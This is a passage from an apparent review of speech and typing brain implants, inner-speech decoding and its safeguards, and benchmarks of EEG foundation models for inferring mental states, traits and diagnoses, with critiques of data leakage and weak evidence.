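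Attempted speech means trying to talk even though the muscles no longer produce intelligible words. The person calibrates the decoder by trying to say sentences shown on a screen. A neural network then estimates, every 80 milliseconds, which of 39 English speech sounds the person is attempting, and a language model finds the most likely sequence of words.

*Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* reports that by 2023 two teams had decoded speech at 78 words per minute with a vocabulary of 1,024 words and 62 words per minute with 125,000, compared with about 160 in natural conversation. Calibration then became much faster. A participant known as T15 first used his implant 25 days after surgery, and *An Accurate and Rapidly Calibrating Speech Neuroprosthesis* reports that half an hour of attempted speech was enough for 99.6% accuracy with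 50 words. On the second day of use, after another 1.4 hours of training, accuracy was 90.2% with 125,000 words.

*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark et al., 2026) covers his 19 months of use at home, where he ran the system for more than 3,800 hours without researchers present. He produced 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words per minute, compared with about six on his head-controlled mouse, and kept a full-time job. By the end he needed no more than 20 calibration sentences a day, and often none. When he copied sentences the researchers gave him, the word error rate was below 1% if he tried to voice them (about 31 words per minute) and 3.5% if he only mouthed them (about 50 words per minute).

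Accuracy was lower when T15 chose his own words. He marked 53% of his sentences as exactly right, corrected another 13% himself, and rated 26% as mostly correct, including "he was also creating a video game for killer whales". *From Neurons to Conversation* (2026), a review of speech implants, warns that fluent output like this may exceed what the neural signal supports. T15 could catch such errors because he knew what he had meant to say, but an eavesdropper with the same output could not. His corrections also improved the decoder, since the team trained it on the sentences he had confirmed.

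### Attempted typing

*Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* (Jude, Levi-Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for people who can no longer type. It maps the keyboard to 30 finger movements, with each of the ten fingers extending, flexing or curling. Participant T18 attempted these movements without being able to make them. At his fastest he typed 22 words (110 characters) per minute, with a word error rate of 1.6%. The decoder was accurate after as few as 30 calibration sentences. Participant T17 reached only 47 characters per minute, according to Nature Asia's *Developing a typing device for patients with paralysis* (2026). All six of T18's arrays were in the hand area of the motor cortex, but only two of T17's six were, which may explain part of the gap.

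T18's preparation involved more than 30 sentences. According to the session log released with *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing*, he attempted 496 separate finger movements and 100 calibration sentences over three days before he first typed with live decoding. *Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex* (Hashimoto, Jude and colleagues, 2026) reports that his speed then rose from an average of 34 characters per minute to 91 across seven sessions over two months. The team recalibrated the decoder every day, but its error rate before language-model correction stayed at around 10% of characters. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore attribute the gain in speed to T18 learning a new motor skill.

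Like Brain2Qwerty, the typing implant decodes movements that someone is deliberately trying to make, and the same is true of the attempted-speech implant.

### Speech that people only imagine

Silently saying words in one's head, without trying to move, is much closer to private thought. Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025) studied this inner speech with T12, T15, T16 and T17 in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*. They first used seven short words that had no speech sounds in common. The volunteers tried to say each word aloud, mouthed it, imagined it in three ways (for instance as movements, or as a voice they were hearing), listened to it and read it silently.

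In three of the four volunteers, arrays in the lower part of the speech motor cortex distinguished the words above chance (14%) in all seven conditions. For T12, a classifier identified 98% of the words she attempted aloud and 73% of those she imagined speaking. For T16, it identified 92% of the words she only heard and 80% of those she tried to say. Imagined words produced much the same activity as attempted ones, but weaker. A decoder trained entirely on attempted speech can therefore pick up imagined speech by accident, and it did so better than chance in all three volunteers tested on sentences.

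For the sentence test, the team trained decoders on up to an hour of imagined speech and on earlier recordings of attempted speech. The volunteers then imagined sentences the researchers had chosen, and the decoded text appeared in real time. With a 50-word vocabulary, the word error rate was 14% for T15, 24% for T12 and 33% for T16. Only T15 and T16 tried a 125,000-word vocabulary, with error rates of 26% and 54% respectively. These results are far better than any from outside the skull, where decoders of imagined words have mostly performed at chance, but far worse than those for attempted speech. T15 and T16 had also spent months working with the researchers and had agreed to imagine the words on the screen.

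### Inner speech that nobody asked for

Kunz and colleagues then looked for inner speech in tasks that did not call for it. T12 memorised a sequence of three arrows and reproduced it with a joystick. The researchers suspected that she would repeat "up, right, up" to herself, and a classifier could tell sequences apart at all three positions while she was waiting to move. To check that it was not just detecting her plans to move her hand, they gave her a single arrow, which needs no rehearsal, and then a drawing of connected lines, which is easier to remember as a picture. The classifier failed in both cases. The signal was stronger when they told her to remember the arrows in words than when they told her to remember them visually. A decoder trained on her attempts to say the direction words also did better than chance. T16's results were weaker and appeared only once she had started moving.

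In another task, T15 and T16 counted shapes of a particular colour in a grid, with no instruction on how to count. The team ran an inner-speech decoder on the recordings, using a language model that allowed only number words. This model ignored the order of the numbers, so it could not produce a rising sequence by itself, but the decoded numbers rose during each trial. They did not rise when the researchers ran the same analysis on imagined sentences. With the ordinary 125,000-word language model, the decoder output an average of two number words per counting trial for T16 and fewer than one for T15.

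In the most open-ended test, researchers asked volunteers to think about something, such as a favourite film quotation, or to clear their minds. The decoder produced more words when the prompt was verbal, but it could not produce complete, intelligible sentences from free thought. Its output was mostly gibberish, with an occasional plausible phrase, and the researchers declined to publish examples because they could not tell whether the phrases matched the volunteers' thoughts.

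These results show that motor cortex activity reflects some unspoken words even when participants were not asked to imagine them. In each case, though, the researchers had designed the task and knew what to look for. Deciding between "up" and "down", or checking whether numbers increase, takes far less information than transcribing an unknown thought. Kunz and colleagues suggest that decoding may only ever work for concrete verbal activities such as counting or recalling lyrics, since not everyone thinks in words and an inner monologue may not consist of full sentences.

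### Two safeguards

The team tested two ways to keep private speech out of a decoder's output. The first trains the decoder to ignore inner speech. This is possible because attempted and imagined words differ consistently along one direction in the recorded activity, which marks the intention to move. Subtracting the average activity for imagined words from the average for attempted words gives this direction. It appeared even in T17, who can move only his eyes. The researchers trained a network on attempted sentences labelled with their speech sounds and on imagined sentences labelled "silence". The network decoded attempted speech as well as before and produced almost nothing for imagined speech. The researchers ran this test on stored recordings and have not yet confirmed the result in live use.

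The second safeguard is for people who want to communicate by inner speech, whose decoders therefore can't ignore it. The system stays locked until the user imagines a particular keyword. In live tests with T12, it correctly detected the keyword, or its absence, 98.75% of the time. The confidence interval, from 93.2% to 99.97%, is consistent with one mistake in 80 trials. These tests provide little evidence about days of continuous use, when a person might have thousands of chances to unlock the system by accident.

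Both methods help prevent unintended output, but they don't protect users from whoever controls the software. An operator could train a decoder of inner speech by labeling the same imagined sentences with the words they contain instead of "silence," as the researchers did for their sentence test. T15's home system has a privacy mode that stops it from saving data.

### Pretraining across patients

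Long calibration limits both medical and covert use of these decoders, so several groups have tried to shorten it by pretraining models on recordings from many implanted brains.

In *A Cross-Species Neural Foundation Model for End-to-End Speech Decoding*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) pretrained a network to fill in hidden stretches of time in 367 hours of array recordings, 98 from people and 269 from monkeys performing motor tasks. They then fine-tuned it separately for volunteers T12 and T15. On imagined sentences from a 50-word vocabulary, the pretrained versions made 39 to 45% fewer word errors than the same network trained from scratch. The gain was smaller for attempted speech, probably because each volunteer had supplied more than 10,000 labelled attempted sentences and only 500 to 700 imagined ones. Pretraining on human recordings helped more than pretraining on monkey recordings.

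The result is weaker evidence about people the network has not seen, because the pretraining data included recordings of T12 and T15. The network also needs the whole sentence before it can decode any of it, so it cannot be used live in its present form. A simple classifier could separate attempted words from imagined ones in the raw recordings, but the two largely overlapped in the fine-tuned network's embeddings. A filter for private speech would therefore have to work on the raw recordings, or the network would have to be trained explicitly to keep the distinction.

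*Pretraining for Sample-Efficient Neural Interfaces* (Tang, Spalding and Cogan, 2026) reports a stricter test, using recordings from electrodes on the surface of the brain or deeper inside it in patients watching films. Surgeons place these electrodes differently in each person, so the team gave the network each electrode's brain region and its position relative to neighbouring electrodes. Without this information, pretraining gave worse results than using no pretrained network. With it, the team trained a linear probe on one patient and tested it on others, using 15 yes-or-no questions about the film's sound, language and pictures.

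The probe on the pretrained model needed about 164 labelled trials to reach an AUROC of 0.587, where guessing gives 0.5. A probe on unpretrained signals needed 3,500 trials, about 21 times as many, to reach the same score. With all the trials, the pretrained model reached only 0.608. The improvement also appeared in both patients whose recordings the team had left out of pretraining. Some information about what a person is hearing and seeing transfers between brains, but too little to support a reliable inference about a single moment.

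Aligning recordings from patients who perform the same speech task appears to work better. In *Shared latent representations of speech production for cross-patient speech decoding*, Spalding, Duraivel and colleagues (2026) combined recordings from several patients kept awake during brain surgery. According to Duke University School of Medicine's *A new path for brain-to-speech tech*, a working decoder then needed as little as five minutes of recordings from a new patient, who still had to speak on request with electrodes on the brain.

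So far, pretraining has shortened calibration more than it has widened what a decoder can infer, which depends more on where the electrodes sit. Scientific American describes work by Richard Andersen's group at the California Institute of Technology in the posterior parietal cortex, an area involved in planning and attention. The group decoded inner speech with a very small vocabulary from two people. While a volunteer played blackjack, some neurons tracked the value of the cards, others tracked the running total, and some became active when the player decided whether to take another card. Tom Oxley, chief executive of the implant company Synchron, expects models that combine such recordings with other digital data to infer more and more about people's inner lives. Maryam Shanechi of the University of Southern California, who builds foundation models of brain activity, is sceptical. She points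 out that a decoder can recover only what its training data cover, and those data are hard to collect.

### From a volunteer to a stranger

One person is enough to show that something is possible. T15's case showed that a computer can turn attempted speech into text at home, and Kunz and colleagues showed that inner speech produces detectable activity in the motor cortex. But a few successes are weak evidence of how often a method would work. Decoding imagined sentences succeeded in all three people who tried it. If it worked in only 37% of suitable patients, three successes in a row would still happen about one time in twenty.

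These volunteers also differ from the people whose privacy is in question. They consented to surgery, the surgeons used brain scans to choose the site, and they worked for months with a team that wanted them to succeed. When T17 typed whatever he liked, the researchers could count the errors only by asking him what he had meant. Tang and colleagues asked participants to resist their MRI decoder, but Kunz and colleagues did not ask anyone to resist. T12's signal was weaker when she remembered arrows as pictures, which suggests that resistance might work, but one volunteer following instructions is weak evidence for that.

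The largest extrapolation from these studies is from implants to headsets. Yuste (2025), in *Breakthroughs in Decoding Speech Have Medical Potential but Raise Privacy Concerns*, argued that results like those of the inner-speech study raise the possibility of decoding mental processes with EEG caps. But these results depend on spikes from small groups of neurons, which a cap cannot record. Yuste also wrote that the study's researchers could "detect 125,000 imagined words with 74% precision". The 125,000 is the size of the decoder's dictionary, not the number of words anyone imagined, and the 74% comes from the better of two volunteers, with the other at 46%. Yuste's case for protecting neural data may still be sound on other grounds.

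## Benchmarks of mental states and personal traits in unseen people

Implant decoders are usually used on the person whose recordings they were trained on, whereas EEG foundation models are meant to work on new people. Most of the evidence that they do comes from benchmarks, fixed collections of datasets on which researchers test many models under the same rules.

*OmniEEG-Bench* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the benchmark with the widest range of states and traits. They tested ten foundation models on 58 tasks from 54 datasets. For most tasks, they trained on 80% of the people, used 10% for tuning and tested on the remaining 10%, then repeated this with different splits. They first trained linear probes on the frozen models, then fine-tuned the models. For comparison, they trained two conventional networks on each task, the small EEGNet and the newer EEGConformer.

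The table compares a high-scoring fine-tuned foundation model with one of the conventional networks. All scores are balanced accuracy on people not in the training data.

| Inference | People in dataset | Foundation model | Conventional network | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awake or sedated | 21 | 99.2% (LaBraM) | 80.5% (EEGConformer) | 50% |
| Sleep stage, out of five | 57 | 69.1% (FEMBA) | 45.3% (EEGNet) | 20% |
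| Drowsiness, three levels | 21 | 50.5% (BrainOmni) | 34.2% (EEGNet) | 33% |
| Sex | 203 | 69.2% (CBraMod) | 57.8% (EEGConformer) | 50% |
| Higher or lower depression score | 122 | 70.4% (CBraMod) | 50.0% (both) | 50% |

A tenth of 21 people is two people, so several of these scores are rough.

### Sedation, sleep and seizures

The models are best at telling whether a person is awake. The sedation recordings come from a study of propofol, an anaesthetic that greatly changes the EEG, and even EEGConformer classified four in five correctly.

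Sleep staging results come from more people. Technicians label each 30 seconds of a night as waking, REM sleep or one of three depths of non-REM sleep, largely by looking at the EEG. Neurologists mark seizures in much the same way. These labels partly describe the signal, unlike labels for emotions and psychiatric diagnoses. That probably explains much of the gap in scores.

In *EEG-FM-Bench*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) compared seven EEG foundation models on 14 datasets. One contains overnight recordings of 151 people, 24 of whom were in the test group. When the team fine-tuned each model on all 14 datasets together, the choice of model hardly affected accuracy on sleep stages, which ranged from 70.2% to 72.2%, where guessing gives 20%. BENDR, the oldest of the seven, reached 72.6% when the team fine-tuned it on sleep alone.

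The number of labelled people mattered far more. The sleep dataset in the table has a companion set of only eight people, recorded with the same number of electrodes, and no fine-tuned model in the comparison by Lu and colleagues scored above 28% on it. A model pretrained on thousands of people still needed data from dozens of labelled sleepers to identify sleep stages in someone new.

Seizure detection is a diagnostic use, but it shows how unreliable a good score can be. Xiong and colleagues tested models on two of the 14 people with epilepsy in the Siena dataset, and the best model, EEGPT, reached a balanced accuracy of 83.3%. Lu and colleagues used linear probes on several splits of the same dataset. CBraMod averaged 75.5%, with a standard deviation of 17 points between splits, and REVE averaged 41.9%, which is worse than guessing.

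The area under the precision-recall curve, another common measure, doesn't help here. Xiong and colleagues reported a value above 99% for a frozen BENDR whose balanced accuracy was exactly 50%. The area was most likely calculated with the ordinary clips, which are far more common, as the cases to be found.

The ranking of models on one seizure dataset is also a poor guide to their ranking on another. *NeuroAtlas* (2026) covers 42 datasets with about 260,000 hours of EEG, including 201,000 hours of sleep recordings and 58,000 of epilepsy recordings. It kept every model frozen and found that both the scores and the order of the models shifted substantially between datasets on the same topic.

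### Workload and drowsiness

An employer would be more interested in whether a worker is overloaded or nodding off, but the evidence on this is thinner. One dataset in *OmniEEG-Bench* has recordings of 12 people working at three levels of difficulty. The best linear probe, on the model NeuroLM, identified the level 49.6% of the time in new people, compared with 33% for guessing.

When the same people appeared in the training and test data, which should make the task easier, the best score was only 35.6%. I would expect a real measure of workload to score higher on people in its training data than on unseen people. The opposite result suggests that a score from one or two test people is mostly luck.

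The usual benchmark for drowsiness is SEED-VIG, which has 21 people. Its label is the proportion of time a person's eyes were closed, from 0 to 1. This is a sensible sign of sleepiness, but it isn't a report of how sleepy the person felt. A model could also predict this label to some extent just by detecting blinks.

Lu and colleagues also tested whether the frozen models could predict the exact drowsiness value for new people, and most did no better than always guessing the average. Yet for eight of the ten models, predictions correlated at 0.4 or more with the true values. The models may have followed some of the rise and fall in drowsiness but placed each new person at the wrong level. A few minutes of calibration on each person might fix that, but those people would then no longer be unseen.

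Simple methods perform about as well as large models on these recordings. In *EEG-FM-Compass* (2026), a linear regression on the strength of each brain rhythm had a typical error of 0.249 on the 0-to-1 scale. EEGPT's error was between 0.234 and 0.240, depending on how the researchers adapted it. ShallowConv, a small conventional network, had the lowest error of the three, at 0.229.

### Emotion

Most emotion datasets come from people watching film clips. In SEED, for example, 15 people watched clips chosen to be positive, neutral or negative. Every second of EEG recorded during a negative clip is labeled negative, even if the viewer was bored or distracted.

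| Dataset | People | Categories | Linear probe on new people | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEED | 15 | 3 | 54.3% (REVE) | 33% |
| SEED-IV | 15 | 4 | 33.4% (CBraMod) | 25% |
| SEED-V | 16 | 5 | 29.0% (FEMBA) | 20% |
| FACED | 123 | 9 | 48.1% (CBraMod) | 11% |

CBraMod's FACED score is an outlier. Most of the other models scored between 15% and 20%, including FEMBA, which was pretrained on the same hospital archive as CBraMod. So the difference between the two doesn't come from their pretraining data.

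Xiong and colleagues report higher figures, 72.3% on SEED and 43.3% on SEED-V, but they followed the common practice of testing on people who were also in the training data. Much of the gap probably comes from fine-tuning, though, because under Lu and colleagues' linear probes, REVE scored 57.6% on SEED with familiar people and 54.3% with new ones.

More seriously, neither design tests what people mean by reading emotion. Xiong and colleagues tested people from the training data on new clips. Lu and colleagues tested new people on the same clips used in training, so a decoder could do well by recognising a clip from its soundtrack, cuts and changes of brightness, all of which drive the brain's responses to sound and sight. Only testing new people on new clips would rule this out, and even then the decoder might be detecting something that sad films share, such as slow music.

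DEAP tests feelings more directly, because its labels come from viewers' own ratings of each music video. Across its 32 people, the best of the ten models told pleasant from unpleasant experiences 53.3% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. On recordings of 30 people watching app-style short videos, BrainOmni scored 51.1% on a two-way label of their reactions. These results are what one would expect if the models in the table were mostly picking up the film rather than the viewer's feelings. They don't prove that EEG contains nothing about feelings, since people use rating scales differently, which makes ratings a noisier target than film categories.

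Even a perfect clip decoder would have limited use outside the laboratory. An employee at a desk is not watching one of 15 known clips, and their mood may have no observable cause. To tell whether an employee is unhappy, a company would need a model trained on people's actual moods over days and validated on new people, and none of these datasets provides the data for that.

### Age, sex and personality

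Age and sex have much clearer labels. The main dataset for these traits, MPI-LEMON, has recordings of 203 young and old adults. After fine-tuning, CBraMod identified the sex of new people 69.2% of the time and LaBraM 68.2%. REVE, which was pretrained on far more data than either, did so 53.3% of the time.

The age task is to assign each person to one of four groups. NeuroLM reached 58.2% after fine-tuning. EEGNet and BENDR both scored exactly 33.3%, which is what a model gets by always giving the same answer when there are three groups. One age group may therefore have been missing from the test set, in which case chance is 33% instead of 25%. Either way, NeuroLM did better than chance but could not reliably identify a person's age group.

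The same people also took a personality test, and the models had to classify each person as high or low in extraversion. They did little better than chance. BrainOmni, which had the best average rank across all the tasks with linear probes, scored 53.6%, and REVE scored 50.5%. These results give little support for assessing job applicants' personalities from brain recordings, though a single study of 203 people cannot rule out a weak relationship.

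### Depression and other diagnoses

The results for depression range from near perfection to nothing, depending on the dataset. With linear probes, Lu and colleagues found the following.

| Dataset | People | Comparison | Best score | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDD | 63 | Patients and healthy people | 99.3% (BrainOmni) | 50% |
| MODMA | 53 | Patients and healthy people | 77.3% (FEMBA) | 50% |
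| Depression-resting | 122 | Higher and lower questionnaire scores | 52.2% (FEMBA) | 50% |

If a model had learned what depression looks like in the brain, its results should not vary this much across the three datasets. Part of the difference may be real, because diagnosed patients probably differ more from healthy people than high scorers on a questionnaire differ from low scorers. But patients may also take medication or be recorded under different conditions, and a model can exploit either. The MDD dataset also leaves only about six people for testing, and the largest of the three datasets gave the worst result.

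Fine-tuning raised CBraMod to 70.4% on that largest dataset, which is the figure in the first table. The other nine foundation models scored between 50% and 61%, and both conventional networks scored exactly 50%. The reported variation between runs is zero for every model, so the scores may well come from a single split with about 12 people in the test set. I wouldn't put much weight on CBraMod's lead for that reason.

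Accuracy on other psychiatric labels falls in between. In a dataset of 121 people, frozen models separated adults with ADHD from healthy adults up to 67.3% of the time. On a dataset of 285 people in four psychiatric categories, CBraMod chose the right category 44.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

### The 2025 EEG Foundation Challenge

The largest test of whether EEG reveals a mental trait was a public competition at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. According to the competition's *Data* page, the organisers supplied recordings of more than 3,000 young people doing six tasks, some passive, such as resting, and some active. Their parents had filled in the Child Behavior Checklist, a standard questionnaire about a child's problems. Four scores, designed not to overlap, summarised the answers: internalizing problems, such as anxiety; externalizing problems, such as aggression;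 attention problems; and a general score called the p-factor.

The competition proposal, *EEG Foundation Challenge* (2025), set two tasks. The first was to predict how quickly a person would respond when the contrast of an image changed. The second was to predict a mental-health score for people who were not in the training data. The proposal named the p-factor as that score, but Meta's *Psychopathology prediction*, which re-creates the second task for other researchers, lists the externalizing score as the target, predicted from two-second stretches of EEG.

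The organisers scored each entry by its normalised error:

normalised error = typical prediction error ÷ standard deviation of the true scores

Here the typical error is the root mean square error, which gives extra weight to large errors. A team that ignored the EEG and always guessed the average score would get 1, and a team that predicted every score exactly would get 0.

The NeurIPS EEG competition drew over 8,000 entries from more than 1,000 teams and individuals. On its *Leaderboard*, the winning error for the mental-health task was 0.978, and the next two were 0.985 and 0.988. No other team got below 0.99.

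This gain is small. On a trait scaled like IQ, with a standard deviation of 15 points, always guessing the average would give a typical error of 15 points, and the winning model would reduce it to 14.7. The model explains about 4% of the variation between people (1 minus the square of the normalised error), which is too little for a school to use it to pick out a troubled child.

Even that figure may overstate what the models can do. The organisers admitted they had forgotten to shuffle the test samples, so neighbouring samples probably came from the same child. Some teams exploited this. Two seconds of EEG gives little information about a person, but a team that knew which samples belonged together could combine them into a more reliable prediction.

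The response-time task went better. The winners, from KU Leuven, had an error of 0.887, so their model explained about 21% of the variation. They used a pretrained foundation model, according to Liuyin Yang in *Scaling EEG foundation models on VSC*. Their colleagues built a lightweight network for the mental-health task. A response time is much more like a state than a trait, because the brain is about to produce the response within a second or so.

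The competition's entrants, over a thousand of them, had a cash incentive and recordings of thousands of people, but the best barely beat a method that uses no EEG. This is good evidence that nobody could predict this score well from short stretches of EEG in late 2025. It is weaker evidence that EEG can't predict the underlying trait. Parents' answers are an imperfect measure of a child's behaviour, which limits how well any model can do, and longer recordings might help.

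### Whether pretraining helps

The scores above leave it unclear what the foundation models add over a small network, which takes less compute and is easier to check. Results differ between benchmarks, partly because the benchmarks were designed differently.

*EEG-FM-Bench* compared each pretrained model with an untrained copy of the same network after fine-tuning both, but it included no small conventional networks. Pretraining usually helped, sometimes a lot. REVE scored 70.3% on SEED with pretraining and 51.3% without it. But on imagined movements of the hands and feet, where chance is 25%, it scored 30.6% with pretraining and 31.2% without. Two models pretrained on general time series instead of EEG also did well on some tasks, although one of them, Moment, had the lowest accuracy overall.

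*Are EEG Foundation Models Worth It?* (ICLR 2026) compared foundation models with small neural networks and classical non-neural methods in six test settings, ranging from plentiful data pooled across many people to very little data. Fine-tuned foundation models did well when labelled data was plentiful. When labelled data was scarce, they often failed to beat the small networks or even the classical methods by a statistically significant margin. Linear probes performed poorly throughout.

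*NeuralBench* (2026), from Meta, also finds that foundation models only marginally outperform networks built for each task. *Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale* covers the most models and finds that foundation models beat strong conventional ones on most tasks. It excludes results where a model's pretraining data overlapped with the test dataset. It lists an earlier benchmark, AdaBrain-Bench, as covering four foundation models and four conventional networks.

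| Benchmark | EEG foundation models | Conventional models | Datasets | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues | 7 | None | 14 | Pretraining usually helps, and small models match large ones |
| *Are EEG Foundation Models Worth It?* | 8 | 4 | 10 | Ahead with plentiful labels, often level with few |
| *NeuralBench* | 6 | 8 | 94 | Marginally ahead |
| *NeuroAtlas* | 10 | 7 | 42 | Rankings change between datasets |
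| Lu and colleagues | 10 | 2 | 54 | Larger and more broadly trained models rank higher |
| *Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale* | 30 | 25 | 23 | Ahead on most tasks, regardless of size |

These results conflict less than they seem to, partly because the benefit of pretraining depends on the amount of labelled data. *Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale* compared ten models fine-tuned with and without pretraining, using from 2% to 100% of the available labels. Pretraining added an average of 0.4 points with 2% of the labels and 8.2 with all of them. This contradicts the usual argument for pretraining, that it makes up for a shortage of labels. It also fits the ICLR result, since pretraining will show little advantage on a benchmark with small datasets and more on one with large datasets.

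How far foundation models come out ahead also depends on the baseline. In detecting Alzheimer's disease, Zare found that three foundation models beat simple classical methods by 1.7 to 3.0 points, but a better-tuned classical method cut the lead to 0.1. Lu and colleagues used two general-purpose networks as baselines on tasks ranging from sleep to speech. Seven of their ten foundation models ranked above EEGConformer after fine-tuning, but only five did with linear probes.

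### Whether scale helps

Lu and colleagues found that models with more parameters, and models pretrained on more datasets, tended to have better average ranks. The preprint of *EEG-FM-Bench* concluded nearly the opposite, that compact models "consistently outperform significantly larger models". Its best performers were EEGPT and CBraMod, and CBraMod has about a fourteenth as many parameters as REVE. The version published at the ICML conference concludes only that scale alone does not fully explain how well a model transfers.

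Both patterns can be true because Lu and colleagues ranked the foundation models mainly against one another. Ranks also ignore the size of the differences. Only two points separate the first and last of the seven models that Xiong and colleagues tested on sleep. If larger models score half a point higher on most tasks, their average rank will be clearly better, but a well-tuned small network may still match them on any given task.

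The link Lu and colleagues found is also modest. For each dataset, they correlated the models' ranks with the number of datasets each was pretrained on. The median correlation was −0.27, where −1 would mean that the most broadly trained model always came first. Rank was most strongly linked to the year of publication. Newer models tend to be larger, more broadly trained and better designed, and ten models are too few to separate these causes.

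Comparing versions of the same model makes the effect of size somewhat clearer. In *Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale*, the 69-million-parameter REVE outperformed its larger version, and the small version of ST-EEGFormer, the KU Leuven model, outperformed its larger ones. Yang reports the reverse for ST-EEGFormer, whose large version ranked first among all the models in the ICLR paper. The two teams used different tasks, and their disagreement suggests that any effect of size is small.

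The evidence that more pretraining data helps is firmer, because it comes from a controlled experiment. The REVE team pretrained the same network on 600 hours of EEG and then on progressively more, up to 30,000 hours, keeping everything else the same. After fine-tuning, the average score rose by 4.2 points on new people and by 6.7 points on people who were also in the training data.

Lu and colleagues found that performance was only weakly linked to hours of pretraining data and more strongly linked to the number of datasets. The two findings are compatible if variety matters most, because a larger sample from a mixed archive will usually contain more kinds of recording. Pretraining on a single hospital's archive provides many hours of data but little variety.

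Xiong and colleagues offer a reason why the gains are small. Training adjusts a network's parameters in whatever direction reduces its errors. Using the same recordings, the researchers compared the direction that improved gap-filling with the direction that improved the classification of sleep, emotion and so on. On most datasets, the two directions were unrelated or opposed. Getting better at filling gaps therefore doesn't necessarily make a network better at inferring anything a user wants to know. This agrees with what Maye-Lasserre and colleagues found when they pretrained on scrambled recordings.

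A 4.2-point gain from 50 times as much data is about 2.5 points for each tenfold increase. If that rate held, an archive ten times the size of REVE's, about 600,000 hours, would add two or three points to the average score on new people. That might slightly improve a model that already stages sleep well, but it would not make a useful test of a model that explains 4% of the variation in children's behaviour.

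## Negative controls that show what the models rely on

A classifier can score well on a mental state or a diagnosis without detecting it. It may instead recognise people it was trained on, or the clinic or equipment that produced a recording, if most of the patients came from one place. Researchers check for this with negative controls, which are tests that should fail if the claimed explanation is right. If a model detects dementia, its accuracy should fall to chance when researchers shuffle the diagnoses, and an untrained copy of the network should do clearly worse. Several groups ran such controls on EEG models in 2026, and the results make some benchmark scores harder to interpret.

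### The same people in training and test data

The best-known shortcut comes from splitting recordings at random. Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG*, measured how much this can raise a model's accuracy. They used recordings from 49 people with Alzheimer's disease and 49 people who complained of memory problems but had no diagnosed impairment. They cut the recordings into two-second segments and trained a neural network from an earlier study without changing its design. When they assigned segments to training and test data at random, the network was 99.8% accurate. When they kept all of each person's segments in either the training or the test data, accuracy fell to 53.0%, which was indistinguishable from guessing.

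With the random split, the network could do well just by recognising the 98 people. Seizure detection is less vulnerable to this because every patient contributes clips with and without a seizure, so recognising the patient doesn't reveal which clips contain one. In recordings of 14 people with epilepsy, accuracy still fell from 79.1% to 65.1% when the network was tested on patients it hadn't been trained on, perhaps because it had learned what each patient's own seizures looked like.

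Brookshire and colleagues then examined 63 studies that had used deep learning on EEG to identify disorders. Only 17 had clearly avoided putting the same person's data in both the training and test sets. The problem has persisted since that review. *Subject-independent classification of ADHD from pediatric EEG* reports that conventional classifiers lost more than 24 percentage points of accuracy on recordings of 121 children when the researchers split the data by child, although a compact neural network still reached 72.7%. *Window leakage in clinical EEG machine learning* points out that no architecture can correct a split that puts the same participants in both sets.

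Splitting the data by person removes only this shortcut. The Alzheimer's patients in the 2024 study were on average ten years older than the comparison group, so a classifier that detected only age could have done well on new people from the same clinic.

### A stress score of 90%

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Theory to Application*, fine-tuned LaBraM to detect stress in 18 graduate students in Taiwan. The students completed a questionnaire on stress, anxiety and depression, then sat in their classroom for five minutes with their eyes open while the team recorded their EEG. The team kept 82 recordings, 19 of them labelled as elevated stress. The best model reached a balanced accuracy of 90.47% from five seconds of EEG.

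That result came from the best of four random splits of the data. The others gave 87.05%, 87.01% and 66.84%. The team split the data by recording rather than by person, so one student's recordings could be in both the training and test sets. Each test set also had only two recordings with elevated stress, which determined half of the balanced accuracy.

*The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models* (Lin, Wu and Jung, 2026) re-examines this dataset, using 70 recordings from 17 students. Fourteen of the 17 had the same label in every recording, so a model could predict their stress level by recognising them. When no student appeared in both the training and test data, LaBraM, CBraMod and REVE scored between 43% and 50%, whether frozen or fine-tuned, where guessing gives 50%. Conventional methods scored between 48% and 55%.

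Jung is an author of both papers, and according to the later one, both results can be correct under their own protocols. The two studies also kept different recordings and used different fine-tuning settings, so recognising students may not explain the whole gap of about 45 points.

One result from Wang and colleagues supports pretraining. The pretrained LaBraM averaged 81.0%, compared with 53.8% for an untrained copy. But pretraining may have helped the network recognise individual students. In *DEFT*, Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that a simple classifier could identify people more easily from CBraMod's embeddings than from raw EEG, but the embeddings made the target labels only slightly easier to predict.

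### How much of an embedding is about the person

Even a subject-disjoint score is ambiguous, because the model may have found either a real sign of the condition or stable personal traits that happen to go with the condition in a small group. Lin and colleagues call this ambiguity the Identity Trap. They ran three models on four datasets, which they chose by whether a person's label can change and whether other researchers have established an EEG marker for that label, meaning a difference that recurs across people.

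| Task | People | Label changes within a person | Accepted marker | Foundation models | Best conventional method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental arithmetic or rest | 36 | Yes | Yes | 69.4–75.5% | 84.7% |
| Alzheimer's or healthy | 65 | No | Yes | 75.1–81.4% | 79.3% |
| Sleep-deprived or rested | 36 | Yes | No | 48.1–55.6% | 54.2% |
| Stressed or not | 17 | Rarely | No | 42.9–49.7% | 54.5% |

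Doing arithmetic changes the theta rhythm at the front of the head and the alpha rhythm at the back, and Alzheimer's disease slows and weakens that alpha rhythm. The proposed markers of stress are disputed. The team put sleep deprivation in the "no marker" group because the paper that introduced the dataset doesn't name a marker, which is a weaker reason than a dispute over proposed markers.

Each five-second stretch of recording becomes one embedding, which can be pictured as a point in space. The team measured how much of the spread among these points comes from differences between people:

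person share = Σ (stretches from that person × squared distance from the person's average to the overall average) ÷ total squared distance of all points from the overall average

The label share uses the same formula, but with the average for each label instead of each person. In the frozen models, the person share ranged from 18.5% to 58.8% and the label share from 0.5% to 6.6%.

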